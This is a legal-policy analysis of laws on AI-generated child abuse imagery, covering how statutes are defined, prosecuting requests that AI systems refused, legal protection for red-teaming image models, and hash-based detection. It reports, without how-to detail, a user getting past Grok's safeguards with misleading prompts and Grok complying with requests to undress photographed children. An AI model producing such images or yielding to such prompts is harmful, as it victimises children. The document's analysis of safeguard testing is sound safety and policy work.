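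An obscenity law avoids that problem. The prosecutor must prove all three parts of the *Miller* test, but not that the child exists or that the picture looks real. Courts have upheld this approach for distribution and receipt, but it fails for possession at home, at least in the Seventh Circuit. An obscenity conviction can also carry lighter consequences. Under federal law, a child pornography conviction brings sex-offender registration and mandatory supervised release, while a conviction under section 1466A does not. The ENFORCE Act would apply both to the obscenity offence, remove its time limit for prosecution, and create a presumption in favour of detention before trial. The Senate passed the bill in December 2025, and as of August 2026 it was awaiting action in the House.

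Violations are easiest to prove under a ban on any depiction of a minor in sexual conduct, but such a ban is also the easiest to challenge as unconstitutional. North Dakota's 2025 law may be an example. According to the state's Legislative Council, it expanded the definition of "minor" to include a computer-generated visual representation of one. Unless other wording limits this to realistic or obscene images, the law covers material that the Supreme Court has said a legislature can't ban. Wyoming has prohibited computer-generated depictions since 2021 whether or not an actual child was involved, and WashU Law's *Explicit Images* reports that many states have clarified their laws in the same way. Such laws remain valid when the picture shows a real child or is obscene, but they are open to challenge in other cases.

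California's wording, "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age", is close to the federal language that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. The California bill's sponsors evidently saw the danger. As introduced, the bill also required the image to meet the state's definition of obscenity, according to Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*.

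### Three images under each definition

Suppose police find three pictures, each showing a child in sexually explicit conduct. Someone made the first by altering an ordinary photograph of a schoolgirl. The second is a photorealistic AI image of a child who does not exist, and the third is a drawing of an invented child.

| Definition in the statute | Altered photo of a real child | Photorealistic image of no real child | Drawing |
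|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable real child | Covered, and on firm ground if people can recognise her | Not covered | Not covered |
| Indistinguishable from a real child | Covered if the alteration is convincing | Covered, but open to challenge unless obscene | Not covered |
| Obscenity | Covered if obscene | Covered if obscene, except for possession at home | Covered if obscene, except for possession at home |
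| Any depiction of a minor | Covered, and on firm ground because she is real | Covered, but open to challenge unless obscene | Covered, but open to challenge unless obscene |

The exception for possession at home follows the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, which other courts may not adopt.

For an altered photo of a real child, the simplest law is also the safest. The prosecutor can call the girl, or someone who knows her, as a witness and needn't argue about artistic value or community standards. An obscenity charge would be a poor substitute, particularly for fake nudes, because a jury may not find nudity alone obscene. However, the state's statute has to be worded to cover altered photos. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025) describes the case of a young teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude.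 The Colorado Supreme Court held that the law in force before the recent amendments did not cover such pictures, even though the classmates were real.

Photorealistic synthetic images are the hard case because police may not know that they are synthetic. If police can't establish where an image came from, a law limited to identifiable children is useless, and a traditional CSAM law requires proof that the image shows a real child. A law based on whether the image looks real lets the case go ahead. If the image later turns out to be synthetic, the conviction may depend on whether the prosecutor also proved obscenity, so it is safer to plead both realism and obscenity from the start.

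A legislature that wants to criminalize drawings can rely only on obscenity law. A realism test excludes them by design, and a ban on all depictions would not let prosecutors safely charge any images that obscenity law doesn't already cover.

Slides that the Alaska Legislature published for Vance's bill, House Bill 47, describe a design that fits these results. The bill would extend the existing CSAM law to AI images of identifiable children, and separately criminalise wholly synthetic images that are both realistic and obscene. It would not cover drawings or wholly synthetic images that aren't obscene, but it would be much harder to overturn as a result. It doesn't solve the problem of possession at home. A drafter could put possession of synthetic images in a separate clause and provide that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that clause down.

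### How many states have a law

The blueprint's count of 45 states is out of date. The North Dakota Legislative Council, citing the same source, Enough Abuse, gives 46 as of August 2026. The addition is probably Maine, where an emergency law signed on 16 April 2026 covers both modified images of identifiable children and wholly generated ones. The law's preamble, in BillTrack50's *An Act to Protect Children from Technology-facilitated Sexual Abuse* (2025), says that people were already making such material and that the state could not prosecute them. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) traces the concern to a man whose use of AI had exposed the loophole the previous summer.

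The remaining states have moved more slowly, although no one defends the material. The Alaska House passed Vance's bill unanimously in February 2026, after adding provisions that would severely limit children's access to social media. In *The question of who has standing to sue*, Evans (2026) found no public opposition to Ohio's Senate Bill 163, although it had been in committee for nearly a year. According to the Ohio Legislature, the bill also requires watermarks on AI products and prohibits identity fraud using a replica of a person. The argument over who can sue presumably concerns those parts. The state senate passed the bill in May (Ohio Senate, *Senate Passes Johnson, Blessing Bill Criminalizing AI Child Pornography*, 2026), and it then went to a House committee. In Vermont, a 2026 bill would cover computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from an actual child" (Vermont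 General Assembly, *H.875*, 2026). Alaska and Ohio might have moved faster with bills on this subject alone.

Other trackers give much lower totals. Davis cites MultiState, a government relations firm, which counted 28 states in January 2026, and the National Association of Attorneys General counts "at least thirty" as of July. The gap is too large for a few months of legislation to explain. Enough Abuse counts laws on AI-generated *or* computer-edited CSAM, so a state that covers only altered pictures of real children could qualify. The association counts states that amended their child pornography statutes to cover generative AI expressly, and MultiState counts bans on creating AI-generated CSAM. An older statute with broad wording might appear on only one list.

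Enough Abuse's total therefore doesn't reliably show whether a prosecutor in a given state can charge someone over a wholly synthetic image. *The Emerging Danger of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Terkovich, 2025) surveyed statutes nationwide and concluded that few states had effective laws on such material. Legislatures have passed more laws since then, but none of these counts separates laws that would survive a constitutional challenge from those that might not.

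### The argument over images of no real child

The legal argument is about pictures of children who don't exist, and there is little dispute about altered pictures of real children. Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

The free-speech objection is that a state can imprison someone over a picture only if there is a victim or the picture is at least obscene, not merely because it disgusts people. Banning possession also raises concerns about the privacy of the home. Reason magazine made this objection to the California bill in 2024, noting that even an obscenity requirement would not make a ban on mere possession constitutional. The Seventh Circuit has since reached the same conclusion about the federal law.

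Prosecutors and legislators reply mainly that cases would be hard to prove. Maine's preamble says it is increasingly difficult to tell unaltered CSAM from modified or generated images. In *Anderegg*, the government added that investigators could waste time searching for children who do not exist, delaying help for real ones. Enough Abuse has warned that offenders may also disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated. If the law protects synthetic images, every defendant has a reason to claim that his are synthetic.

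Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Free Speech Coalition* (2002), but wrote that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating some "lawful speech" if technology made it impossible to enforce the laws against real CSAM. An article in Route Fifty (2025) suggested that technology may have reached that point. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, also thinks that AI-generated CSAM at scale warrants another look at the Court's reasoning.

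Thomas's test is demanding, though, because it depends on whether technology is actually thwarting prosecutions. The *Anderegg* judges cite evidence that AI images add to investigators' workload, but no prosecution over real CSAM that failed because the defendant claimed the images were AI-generated. Records of such failures would help the government's case more than further descriptions of how realistic the images have become. A legislature can also ease the problem of proof without banning protected images by making the defendant show that no child was involved, as the federal defence does.

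Two of the three *Anderegg* judges suggested a different argument in a concurring opinion. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image models. If models learn from records of real abuse, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. This argument is stronger than the ones the Supreme Court rejected, because it connects the production of the images to real victims. It would need evidence that the CSAM in the training data affects what a model can produce, or that people seek out new CSAM to train on. The government had not raised the argument, and the two judges said the record was too thin to evaluate it.

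They asked the Supreme Court to give guidance if a suitable case arises. Calvert (2026) repeated the request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age*. Until the Court takes such a case, a state that wants to punish people for possessing wholly synthetic images at home is relying on the justices to change the law.

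## Prosecuting attempts that the AI system blocked

When an AI system refuses a request for CSAM, there is no illegal image, so laws against producing, possessing or distributing one don't apply, however clear the request was. OpenAI's second recommendation is that states punish the attempt, so that "deliberate efforts to create CSAM remain prosecutable regardless of whether safeguards intervene".

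Much of this is already law. The main federal CSAM statutes, and section 1466A on obscene depictions of minors, punish an attempt as severely as the completed crime. Nearly every state has a general attempt statute that applies across its criminal code, often with a lower penalty. In North Carolina, for example, the UNC School of Government notes that producing an obscene image of a child is a Class E felony even if the child doesn't exist. An attempt is normally treated as a felony one class lower. The blueprint doesn't identify any state whose law falls short. An explicit clause would mainly settle whether typing a request into an AI system counts as an attempt.

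### The law of attempt and solicitation

To convict someone of an attempt, a prosecutor must prove that the person intended to commit the crime and went beyond preparing for it. The user must want a sexual image of a child, and carelessness is not enough. Someone who expects a refusal and only wants to see the refusal has not attempted the crime.

For the second element, federal courts and many states follow the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962. It requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. Opening an account with an image generator would be preparation, but sending the request goes much further because the user then has nothing left to do but wait. Some states instead consider how close the person came to succeeding. New York's courts look for conduct "dangerously near" the completed crime, and a defendant there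 could argue that he never came near it because the model always refuses such requests. An explicit clause would be most useful in those states.

A defendant might also argue that the crime was impossible because the filter would always have stopped him. Courts usually reject this defense, known as factual impossibility. A thief who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft, and federal courts routinely uphold convictions of adults who tried to entice an undercover officer they believed was a child.

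But nobody can be guilty of attempting something that isn't a crime, so an attempt law has the same gaps as the state's definition of a prohibited image. In the Colorado case about faked nudes of three classmates, prosecutors charged the teenager with six counts, two for each victim, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The law then in force didn't cover the finished pictures, so it wouldn't have covered a refused request for them either.

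Solicitation is the separate offence of asking someone else to commit a crime. It is complete once the request is made, so prosecutors don't have to show a substantial step. However, the Model Penal Code's version requires a request to "another person", and an AI model is not a person. Attempt law fits better, because the Code's examples of a substantial step include soliciting an "innocent agent" to carry out part of the crime. The drafters were thinking of a person who had been duped, but a model plays much the same role.

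Federal law also makes it an offence to solicit CSAM, even if the material doesn't exist, and the Supreme Court upheld this offence in *Williams*. But the Court said it does not cover someone who asks for images they know are virtual, unless the images are obscene. Users of image generators often ask for images they know will be virtual. OpenAI's list of conduct to prohibit includes "attempts to solicit CSAM", which is an attempt at an offence that consists only of making a request. A legislature could avoid these problems by providing that a request to an automated system can be a substantial step.

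### One account at three stages

Suppose a man sends an online image generator a request that could concern either a young adult or a child, and the system refuses. Over the next week he sends a dozen more that clearly ask for a sexual image of a child, and the system refuses them all. He then uploads an ordinary photograph of a girl he knows and asks for a sexual version, which the system also refuses.

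| Stage | Intent | Substantial step | Would the image have been criminal? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous request | Not provable from the request alone | Doubtful, since the purpose is unclear | Unknown | Something outside the chat, such as a confession or related messages |
| Repeated explicit requests | Provable from the wording and from his persistence | Probably | Yes if obscene; otherwise open to challenge | Every request and refusal in full, with times |
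| Photograph of a real child | Strongest | Strongest | Yes, if state law covers altered images of identifiable children | The photograph, the request that came with it, and proof of who she is |

The repeated requests raise an unusual problem of proof. Jurors normally decide whether a picture is obscene by looking at it, but they would have to work out from the defendant's words what this picture would have shown and whether it would have had any serious artistic value. That might be easy only if the request was detailed.

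Refusals are useful evidence, because a user who keeps rewording a request can't easily claim that the system misunderstood him. Warnings are even better evidence, because someone who tries again after seeing one clearly knew what he was doing. ChatGPT's new warnings explain the consequences of looking for abusive material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. If the company reports a user only after several incidents, the case may depend on whether it kept the earlier conversations. Removing a chat from the user's view doesn't necessarily mean deleting it, but the federal duty to preserve evidence begins only when the company makes a report.

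An attempt charge matters most at the third stage. Prosecutors can't charge him with possession, because the photograph he uploaded is innocent and the altered image doesn't exist. But he tried to turn a real girl into the subject of abuse material, so the constitutional objections to banning images of invented children don't apply. If he had uploaded an existing abuse image instead, prosecutors could charge him with possessing it.

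At every stage, the prosecutor also has to prove who was typing. The number of reports about an account is a poor guide to how often its owner attempted the crime, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or even the same piece of content.

### Cases that began with a request to an AI system

The closest publicised case to a blocked attempt comes from Louisiana. *Attorney General Liz Murrill's Louisiana Bureau of Investigation Arrests Slidell Man* describes a tip that a user had uploaded a CSAM image to an AI platform to create sexual content of a child. Agents searched a man's home and arrested him on one count of possessing material showing a child under 13 and two counts of unlawful deepfakes involving a minor. He does not face an attempt charge. The uploaded file supports the possession count regardless of what the AI system did, and the deepfake counts suggest investigators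 believe he succeeded in creating at least some images.

Several other arrests followed tips about images that AI systems apparently did produce:

- In January 2026, Colorado authorities arrested a 72-year-old man on 23 counts of sexual exploitation of a child over material made with online AI tools, according to Boulder County's *72-year-old Boulder Man Arrested for Creation of AI-generated Sexually Exploitative Images* (2026).
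- Nashville police searched a man's home after several tips about his use of Grok between September 2025 and March 2026. He faces a charge of sexual exploitation of a minor, as WGNS's *Rapidly Rising Number of Predators Making Deepfakes of Children Using AI* reports.
- In Pennsylvania, xAI flagged 37 image files in the spring of 2026. CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* says that the county district attorney charged a 66-year-old man with sexually abusing children, possessing child pornography and using a communication facility to commit a crime. Investigators found his phone logged into the flagged account, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026), whose headline wrongly calls the charges federal.

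These are accusations, and none of the accounts includes a verdict. In a federal case in Ohio, however, a jury convicted Cody Prater in February 2026 on four counts of receiving and possessing child pornography and obscene depictions of child abuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the evidence included his use of a text-to-image program to turn written prompts into photorealistic abuse images. Before the trial, the judge rejected a First Amendment challenge, ruling that the Constitution does not protect possessing or receiving obscene AI material of this kind. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the Seventh Circuit's later decision in *Anderegg* on possession at home, though *Anderegg* doesn't bind courts in Ohio. Prater also had videos of real children being abused, so his conviction doesn't show how a jury would treat prompts alone.

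xAI has gone after a user itself. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, as Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reported. The complaint alleges that he opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get past Grok's safeguards, according to CNN. If so, the safeguards failed, but the same evidence would help to prove intent in a case where they had held. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story, adds xAI's own figures for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though many investigations must still have been open and one person can be the subject of several reports.

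Prompts that are not part of a crime can also help police investigate it. In 2025 Homeland Security investigators obtained the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data while trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web abuse sites. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that he had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, which were innocuous. According to Red Hot Cyber, the suspect had revealed enough about his life for agents to find him without OpenAI's data, and he now faces a conspiracy charge. In a stalking case with an adult victim, the FBI used a warrant to get the Grok prompts used to make about 200 pornographic videos, Court Watch reports.

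None of these prosecutions rests on refused requests alone. Such cases may exist without being widely known, since a plea to a lesser charge attracts little attention. But police have usually had an image to work with, and the 30,000 reports that NCMEC received in 2025 about users who uploaded a file along with a prompt suggest that police will often have one in future cases. The gap that OpenAI wants to close is real but fairly narrow. It covers requests made only in words and requests to alter an innocent photograph.

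### Objections to punishing a request

Critics can fairly ask whether punishing someone for a blocked request amounts to punishing a fantasy. *Stanley* protects private thoughts, and a prompt can be little more than a thought typed out. But the user is also asking a company to make an image and send it to him. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* points out that commercial platforms deliver the images they generate to their users, and nobody has a constitutional right to receive obscene material, even at home. This argument applies only to requests for images that would have been illegal.

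CSAM laws generally cover visual depictions, so asking a chatbot for a story, however disturbing, is not an attempt to produce CSAM. OpenAI's rules go further and ban accounts that try to get sexual stories about minors, but the company says it reports fictional roleplay to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. Legislatures should keep that distinction clear and not treat a breach of a company's terms as a crime.

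The blueprint addresses such worries mainly by focusing on intentional attempts. OpenAI uses the word "intentional" in the recommendation's heading and "deliberate" in its explanation, but neither word appears in the list of attempts that states should prohibit. Courts would normally read intent into the word "attempt". It would still be sensible for states to write intent into the statute and to require proof that the image would have been illegal if the system had made it.

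The need to prove intent protects people at trial, but they can be banned or investigated before then. On a shared account or device, the company may not know who made the request. Android Authority's *Family claims teenager's X-rated Gemini Live encounter got whole household's Google accounts* (2026) reports an anonymous British family's claim that Google banned all five of their accounts after a 14-year-old had a sexual exchange with its chatbot. Google disputes the story, so it is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible. A logged-in phone shows only that its owner could have sent a request, so investigators would need to compare the times of the requests with other activity on the device. Identifying the user is harder still when an app is built on another company's model, because many people may be using one developer's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers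 to attach a stable identifier to each user so that they can trace misuse to one person.

The person typing the request may also be a child. An attempt law with no special provision for juveniles would apply to a 14-year-old who asks for a fake nude of a classmate and is refused. The harm he intended is serious, but a felony case seems a poor response when the safeguard worked.

Privacy advocates worry instead about "reverse prompt warrants", which police would use to identify everyone who had typed a certain thing, as they have done with Google searches. Pfefferkorn (2025) raises this concern in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, but thought the 2025 warrant was properly drawn because it sought one user, whom investigators already had reason to suspect, and described a specific prompt and two long responses. Making the prompt itself a crime would presumably make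 police more tempted to seek reverse warrants. OpenAI's policy requires demands to unambiguously identify the accounts concerned. It received only 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, though that was twice as many as in the first half.

An attempt law does not require companies to read chats, and OpenAI says its staff review conversations only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. But companies already monitor for abuse, and NCMEC's *Prevention in Generative AI Services* calls for them to report exploitative prompts as well as images. If those prompts are also crimes, a mistaken flag is more likely to lead to a police search. Human review before a report is sent, which the blueprint recommends, therefore protects users as well as helping investigators.

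Filters can also flag people who mean no harm, such as a survivor describing her own abuse or a parent with a medical question. Google once locked a family's account over medical photographs, according to Android Authority. A survivor seeking help does not intend to produce an image and should be safe from conviction, but a ban or a police visit could still do her great harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse, according to Newsroom America.

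Researchers who test safeguards are in a worse legal position, because intent may count against them. A tester may hope the model refuses, but she is deliberately trying to make it produce the image, and a good motive is not usually a defence. She already risks prosecution if the model complies. An explicit attempt clause would make it easier to prosecute her even when the model refuses, so a state that adopts one without protecting good-faith testing could discourage the work that keeps safeguards effective.

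## Legal protection for testing and detection

An AI developer that tests whether its image model can produce CSAM may commit a crime if the model does. Under section 1466A, producing an obscene image of a child carries at least five years in federal prison, and the statute has no exception for testers.

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution over a good-faith test, and few prosecutors would want to bring one. But a company deciding whether to run a test has only the wording of the law to go on. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises a study based on 52 interviews, which found that legal risk is hindering this kind of red-teaming at companies that build mainstream models. Many of the interviewees were teachers, police officers, legislators or victims, so the study can't show how many developers hold back. *How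 Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study, as saying that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits.

Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), after xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025. The article describes how users asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children, and how it often complied. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

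Releasing a model without testing it may also carry legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which deals mainly with German law, argues that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for CSAM that users make with their models.

### What federal law already protects

Section 2258B of the federal criminal code gives a provider and its employees immunity from lawsuits and prosecution, in federal or state court, for carrying out the provider's legal duties to report CSAM and preserve what it reported. The immunity doesn't cover intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or conduct for an unrelated purpose. It also doesn't cover making an image to test a model, because that is neither reporting nor preservation. If the tester then reported the image, the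 immunity would cover only the report.

Federal law also has a narrow defence for people who possess one or two illegal images. They must promptly and in good faith either destroy the images or report them to a law enforcement agency and give it access, without letting anyone else see them. This suits an employee who finds a file by accident, but it is almost useless for a testing programme, which may need thousands of requests and more than one person to examine the results. The defence also covers only possession, so a tester could still be charged with production.

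A tester could also show that she used no real child, which is a defence to some child pornography charges but not to an obscenity charge. She could argue that the image has serious scientific value and is therefore not obscene, but that argument is untested and a company would be unwise to rely on it. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Anderegg*, which covers three states, doesn't help a tester at an office, because it protects possession of obscene synthetic images at home.

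The OpenAI blueprint asks states to protect good-faith work of five kinds. Federal law already covers much of the second and third.

| Activity in the blueprint | Present federal protection | What a state safe harbor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting child exploitation | Section 2258B covers the report that follows, but doesn't mention detection | Clearer protection for staff who handle files during a review |
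| Reporting to NCMEC and cooperating with police | Section 2258B covers required reports | Protection for cooperation beyond the report |
| Preserving evidence | Section 2258B covers required preservation | Protection for material kept before a report goes out |
| Safety research and red-teaming | No general protection | Protection from that state's charges only |
| Developing child-protection technology and best practices | No general protection for work that requires handling CSAM | Protection from that state's charges only |

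OpenAI would exclude "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct" from all five. The word "unlawful" could cancel the protection, so a legislature could instead exclude anything that would be a crime for reasons other than the test itself, such as sharing the images outside the testing team.

The exclusion of negligence is stricter than section 2258B, and a tester might learn only at trial whether a jury considers her storage arrangements careless. Exact rules on storage and access would give her more certainty and make violations easier to prove.

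### Testing without making the image

Few companies publicly discuss their testing for CSAM, and Mithani suggests they may fear legal consequences. One lawful method relies on compositionality, the ability of image models to combine things they learned separately. Thorn suggests that a model able to produce both images of children and images of nude adults can also produce sexual images of children. A developer can therefore check those two abilities separately, using only adult content and harmless pictures of children.

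Thorn's rule shows what a model might be able to do, but not whether its safeguards work. Most general-purpose image models can draw a child, so the rule would flag any of them that can also produce adult nudity, regardless of its safeguards.

A model that seems to lack one of the two abilities may not be safe either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment in which her team automatically filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for one concept, such as images of children. The model could still generate images of a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, and a child wearing glasses is only a harmless stand-in for sexual images of children. But the results suggest that developers can't rely on filtering the training data.

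A developer could also disconnect the image generator and send prohibited requests only to the filter that screens prompts. This would show which requests the filter misses. Only running the full system would show what the generator does with those requests and whether a check on the finished image would catch the result.

*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends that tests be legal and reflect how offenders behave, but these two aims conflict when the test is of an image model.

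Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site where people share image models, nevertheless committed in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety-by-design principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but the company hasn't explained how.

Thorn does less testing than it would like because, according to its engineer David Rust-Smith, "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". The law also slows its work on detection. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, the engineers can't look at the files it got wrong and have to wait for feedback from partners with permission to store and review CSAM.

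### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government announced that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to become "authorised testers" and check AI models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The bill then before Parliament already included a power to authorise tests for child abuse imagery. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explained that the government was extending this power to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images created or shared without consent.

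The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a long list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The defence can cover tests of whether a technology could produce prohibited material, and investigations into whether someone built or adapted it to do so. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

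The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that without tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The Home Office wanted to leave the details to regulations because the technology changes quickly, and it wanted the power to impose fines if an authorised tester ignored the safety conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations but has no vote on who receives an authorisation. The government can also authorise its own officials to run tests. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), a group working on the scheme was to consider how to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after testers who find the work distressing.

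Ministers have had the power to make these regulations since 29 June 2026, but they don't appear to have made them yet. Nobody can use the defence until the regulations exist, so testers still face the "significant legal jeopardy" that a minister described to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026 either. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the testing defence could let approved organisations possess these tools to study them. If ministers bring the offence into force before the testing defence, a charity that studies offenders' tools would have to rely on a separate defence for preventing or investigating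 crime.

The IWF welcomed the plan to let organisations like itself test models. The new scheme will permit testing but not require it, and the IWF also wants the government to make companies evaluate their models before release. In the IWF's March 2026 poll, 78% of British adults agreed that AI companies should have to test products for AI-related harms before releasing them.

### Options for the United States

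Some US states have already acted. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but testers there can still face federal charges. The blueprint's third recommendation would extend this kind of exemption to other states, where testers would face the same federal risk. Most of its value for red-teaming therefore depends on the fourth recommendation, which covers federal policy.

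| Design | Who gets protection | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity in a federal statute | Companies' employees and contractors, or a wider group if Congress chooses | It lasts, and Congress could also bar state charges, as it did in section 2258B | Congress has to pass it |
| Justice Department policy | Anyone who meets its terms | The department can act quickly | A later administration can withdraw it, and states can still prosecute |
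| Private agreement with the department | One company | The terms can fit that company's tests | The department can't negotiate with every developer |
| Licensed testers | Companies, charities or researchers that the government approves | Officials can check applicants and inspect their work | Approval takes time and money |
| Testing under government supervision | Officials and the companies working with them | The images stay in a controlled setting | Developers have to wait for officials each time they change a model |

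Pfefferkorn prefers a tightly drafted statute and suggested a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. After the Grok episode, she called for immediate hearings, Newser reported. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a safe harbor since then.

The Justice Department could offer some protection sooner by treating CSAM testing as it has treated good-faith computer security research since 2022. A public letter announcing that policy would reassure companies, but only while the policy lasted. An executive order could also be short-lived. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office, including one that had led to a report calling for more research on how to red-team models for CSAM.

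In the blueprint, OpenAI asks federal policymakers to protect good-faith red-teaming of image models "with the U.S. Department of Justice", but it doesn't choose between these designs. The phrase could mean a promise from the department not to prosecute, or tests in which the department takes part. A promise would suit a developer that tests every new version of a model. Joint testing would give the public more assurance but would probably be slower. Rust-Smith says that having to work through outside partners already slows Thorn down.

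OpenAI also asks for support for "aligned federal proposals" on reporting, evidence and accountability, and for fewer gaps between jurisdictions, but it names no bill. Two bills from 2025 show how much this leaves open:

- The STOP CSAM Act would require providers to indicate in their CyberTipline reports whether AI played a part in making an image, if that information is reasonably available. According to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), a provider that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. The Stanford interviews found that mainstream platforms don't systematically try to tell whether the CSAM they report is AI-generated. A provider that never tries might escape the penalty, because it would have no such information to leave out.
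- A bill by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns CSAM in AI training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI*. A company that cleans its data would benefit. Someone who makes an image to test a finished model apparently would not.

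A politician could support either bill, call it federal alignment, and leave the testers' problem where it is.

### Whether a safe harbor would shield careless companies

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill see protection for red-teaming as a favour to Big Tech, which they think the government should punish instead. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer.

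That doubt is reasonable. A safe harbor helps companies that want to test but are afraid to, and it removes an excuse for the others, but it can't make an indifferent company look for faults or fix them. Legislators would have to impose a duty to test, like the one IWF wants, and they could hardly do that while the full test might be a crime.

A more serious worry is that a company could use the safe harbor to escape responsibility for a dangerous product. The statute should therefore protect only the making of images in a planned test, not images that users make later or a decision to release a model that failed the test.

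Legislators would also have to decide whether test results can be used as evidence in court. A complete ban would let a company discover that its model produces CSAM, release the model anyway and keep the results out of court. But if the results can always be used, lawyers may advise companies not to test at all. A sensible compromise would protect companies that fix a fault before release and let courts see the records of those that don't.

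Other conditions would make the protection hard to abuse. A company could be required to record the purpose of a test and the names of the testers before starting. Testers could be required to work on an isolated system, use no photographs of real children, and delete the images once they have recorded the result. An outside inspector could check the logs. These rules would also help distinguish a real tester from an employee who first claims to have been testing after someone finds the files.

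Offenders might also pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would keep out most impostors but also exclude independent researchers, who already have weak protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research on its systems.

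Under Pfefferkorn's rule, a researcher would need a contract with the company whose product she wants to examine, and the companies with the worst safeguards may be the least willing to offer one. Licensing has an advantage because a public authority could approve a university or a charity without the company's consent. The company could still close the researcher's account unless the law prohibited that.

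## Detecting abuse images with hashes and classifiers

Most services receive too many files for staff to look at each one, so software screens them for CSAM first. It can compare files with a list of known CSAM or estimate from a file's content whether it is CSAM. The blueprint asks for audited AI to do this work, but until November 2026 no developer had published a model card for a CSAM classifier. A model card is the standard document describing how a developer trained and tested a model and where the model performs badly.

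### Matching known files

NCMEC supplies companies with digital fingerprints called hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from files. In hash matching, a provider computes the hash of each upload and checks it against a list of these hashes. The list contains no pictures, so a company can check for CSAM without holding any.

Exact hashing almost never gives two different files the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. But resizing a picture changes its hash, and pictures are often resized when people share them.

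Perceptual hashing deals with such copies by recording what a picture looks like. PDQ, a free method from Meta, shrinks the picture to a small grey version, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and stores that pattern as a hash of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions where their hashes differ. Hashes of unrelated pictures typically differ in about half the positions, while those of a picture and its resized copy differ in only a few.

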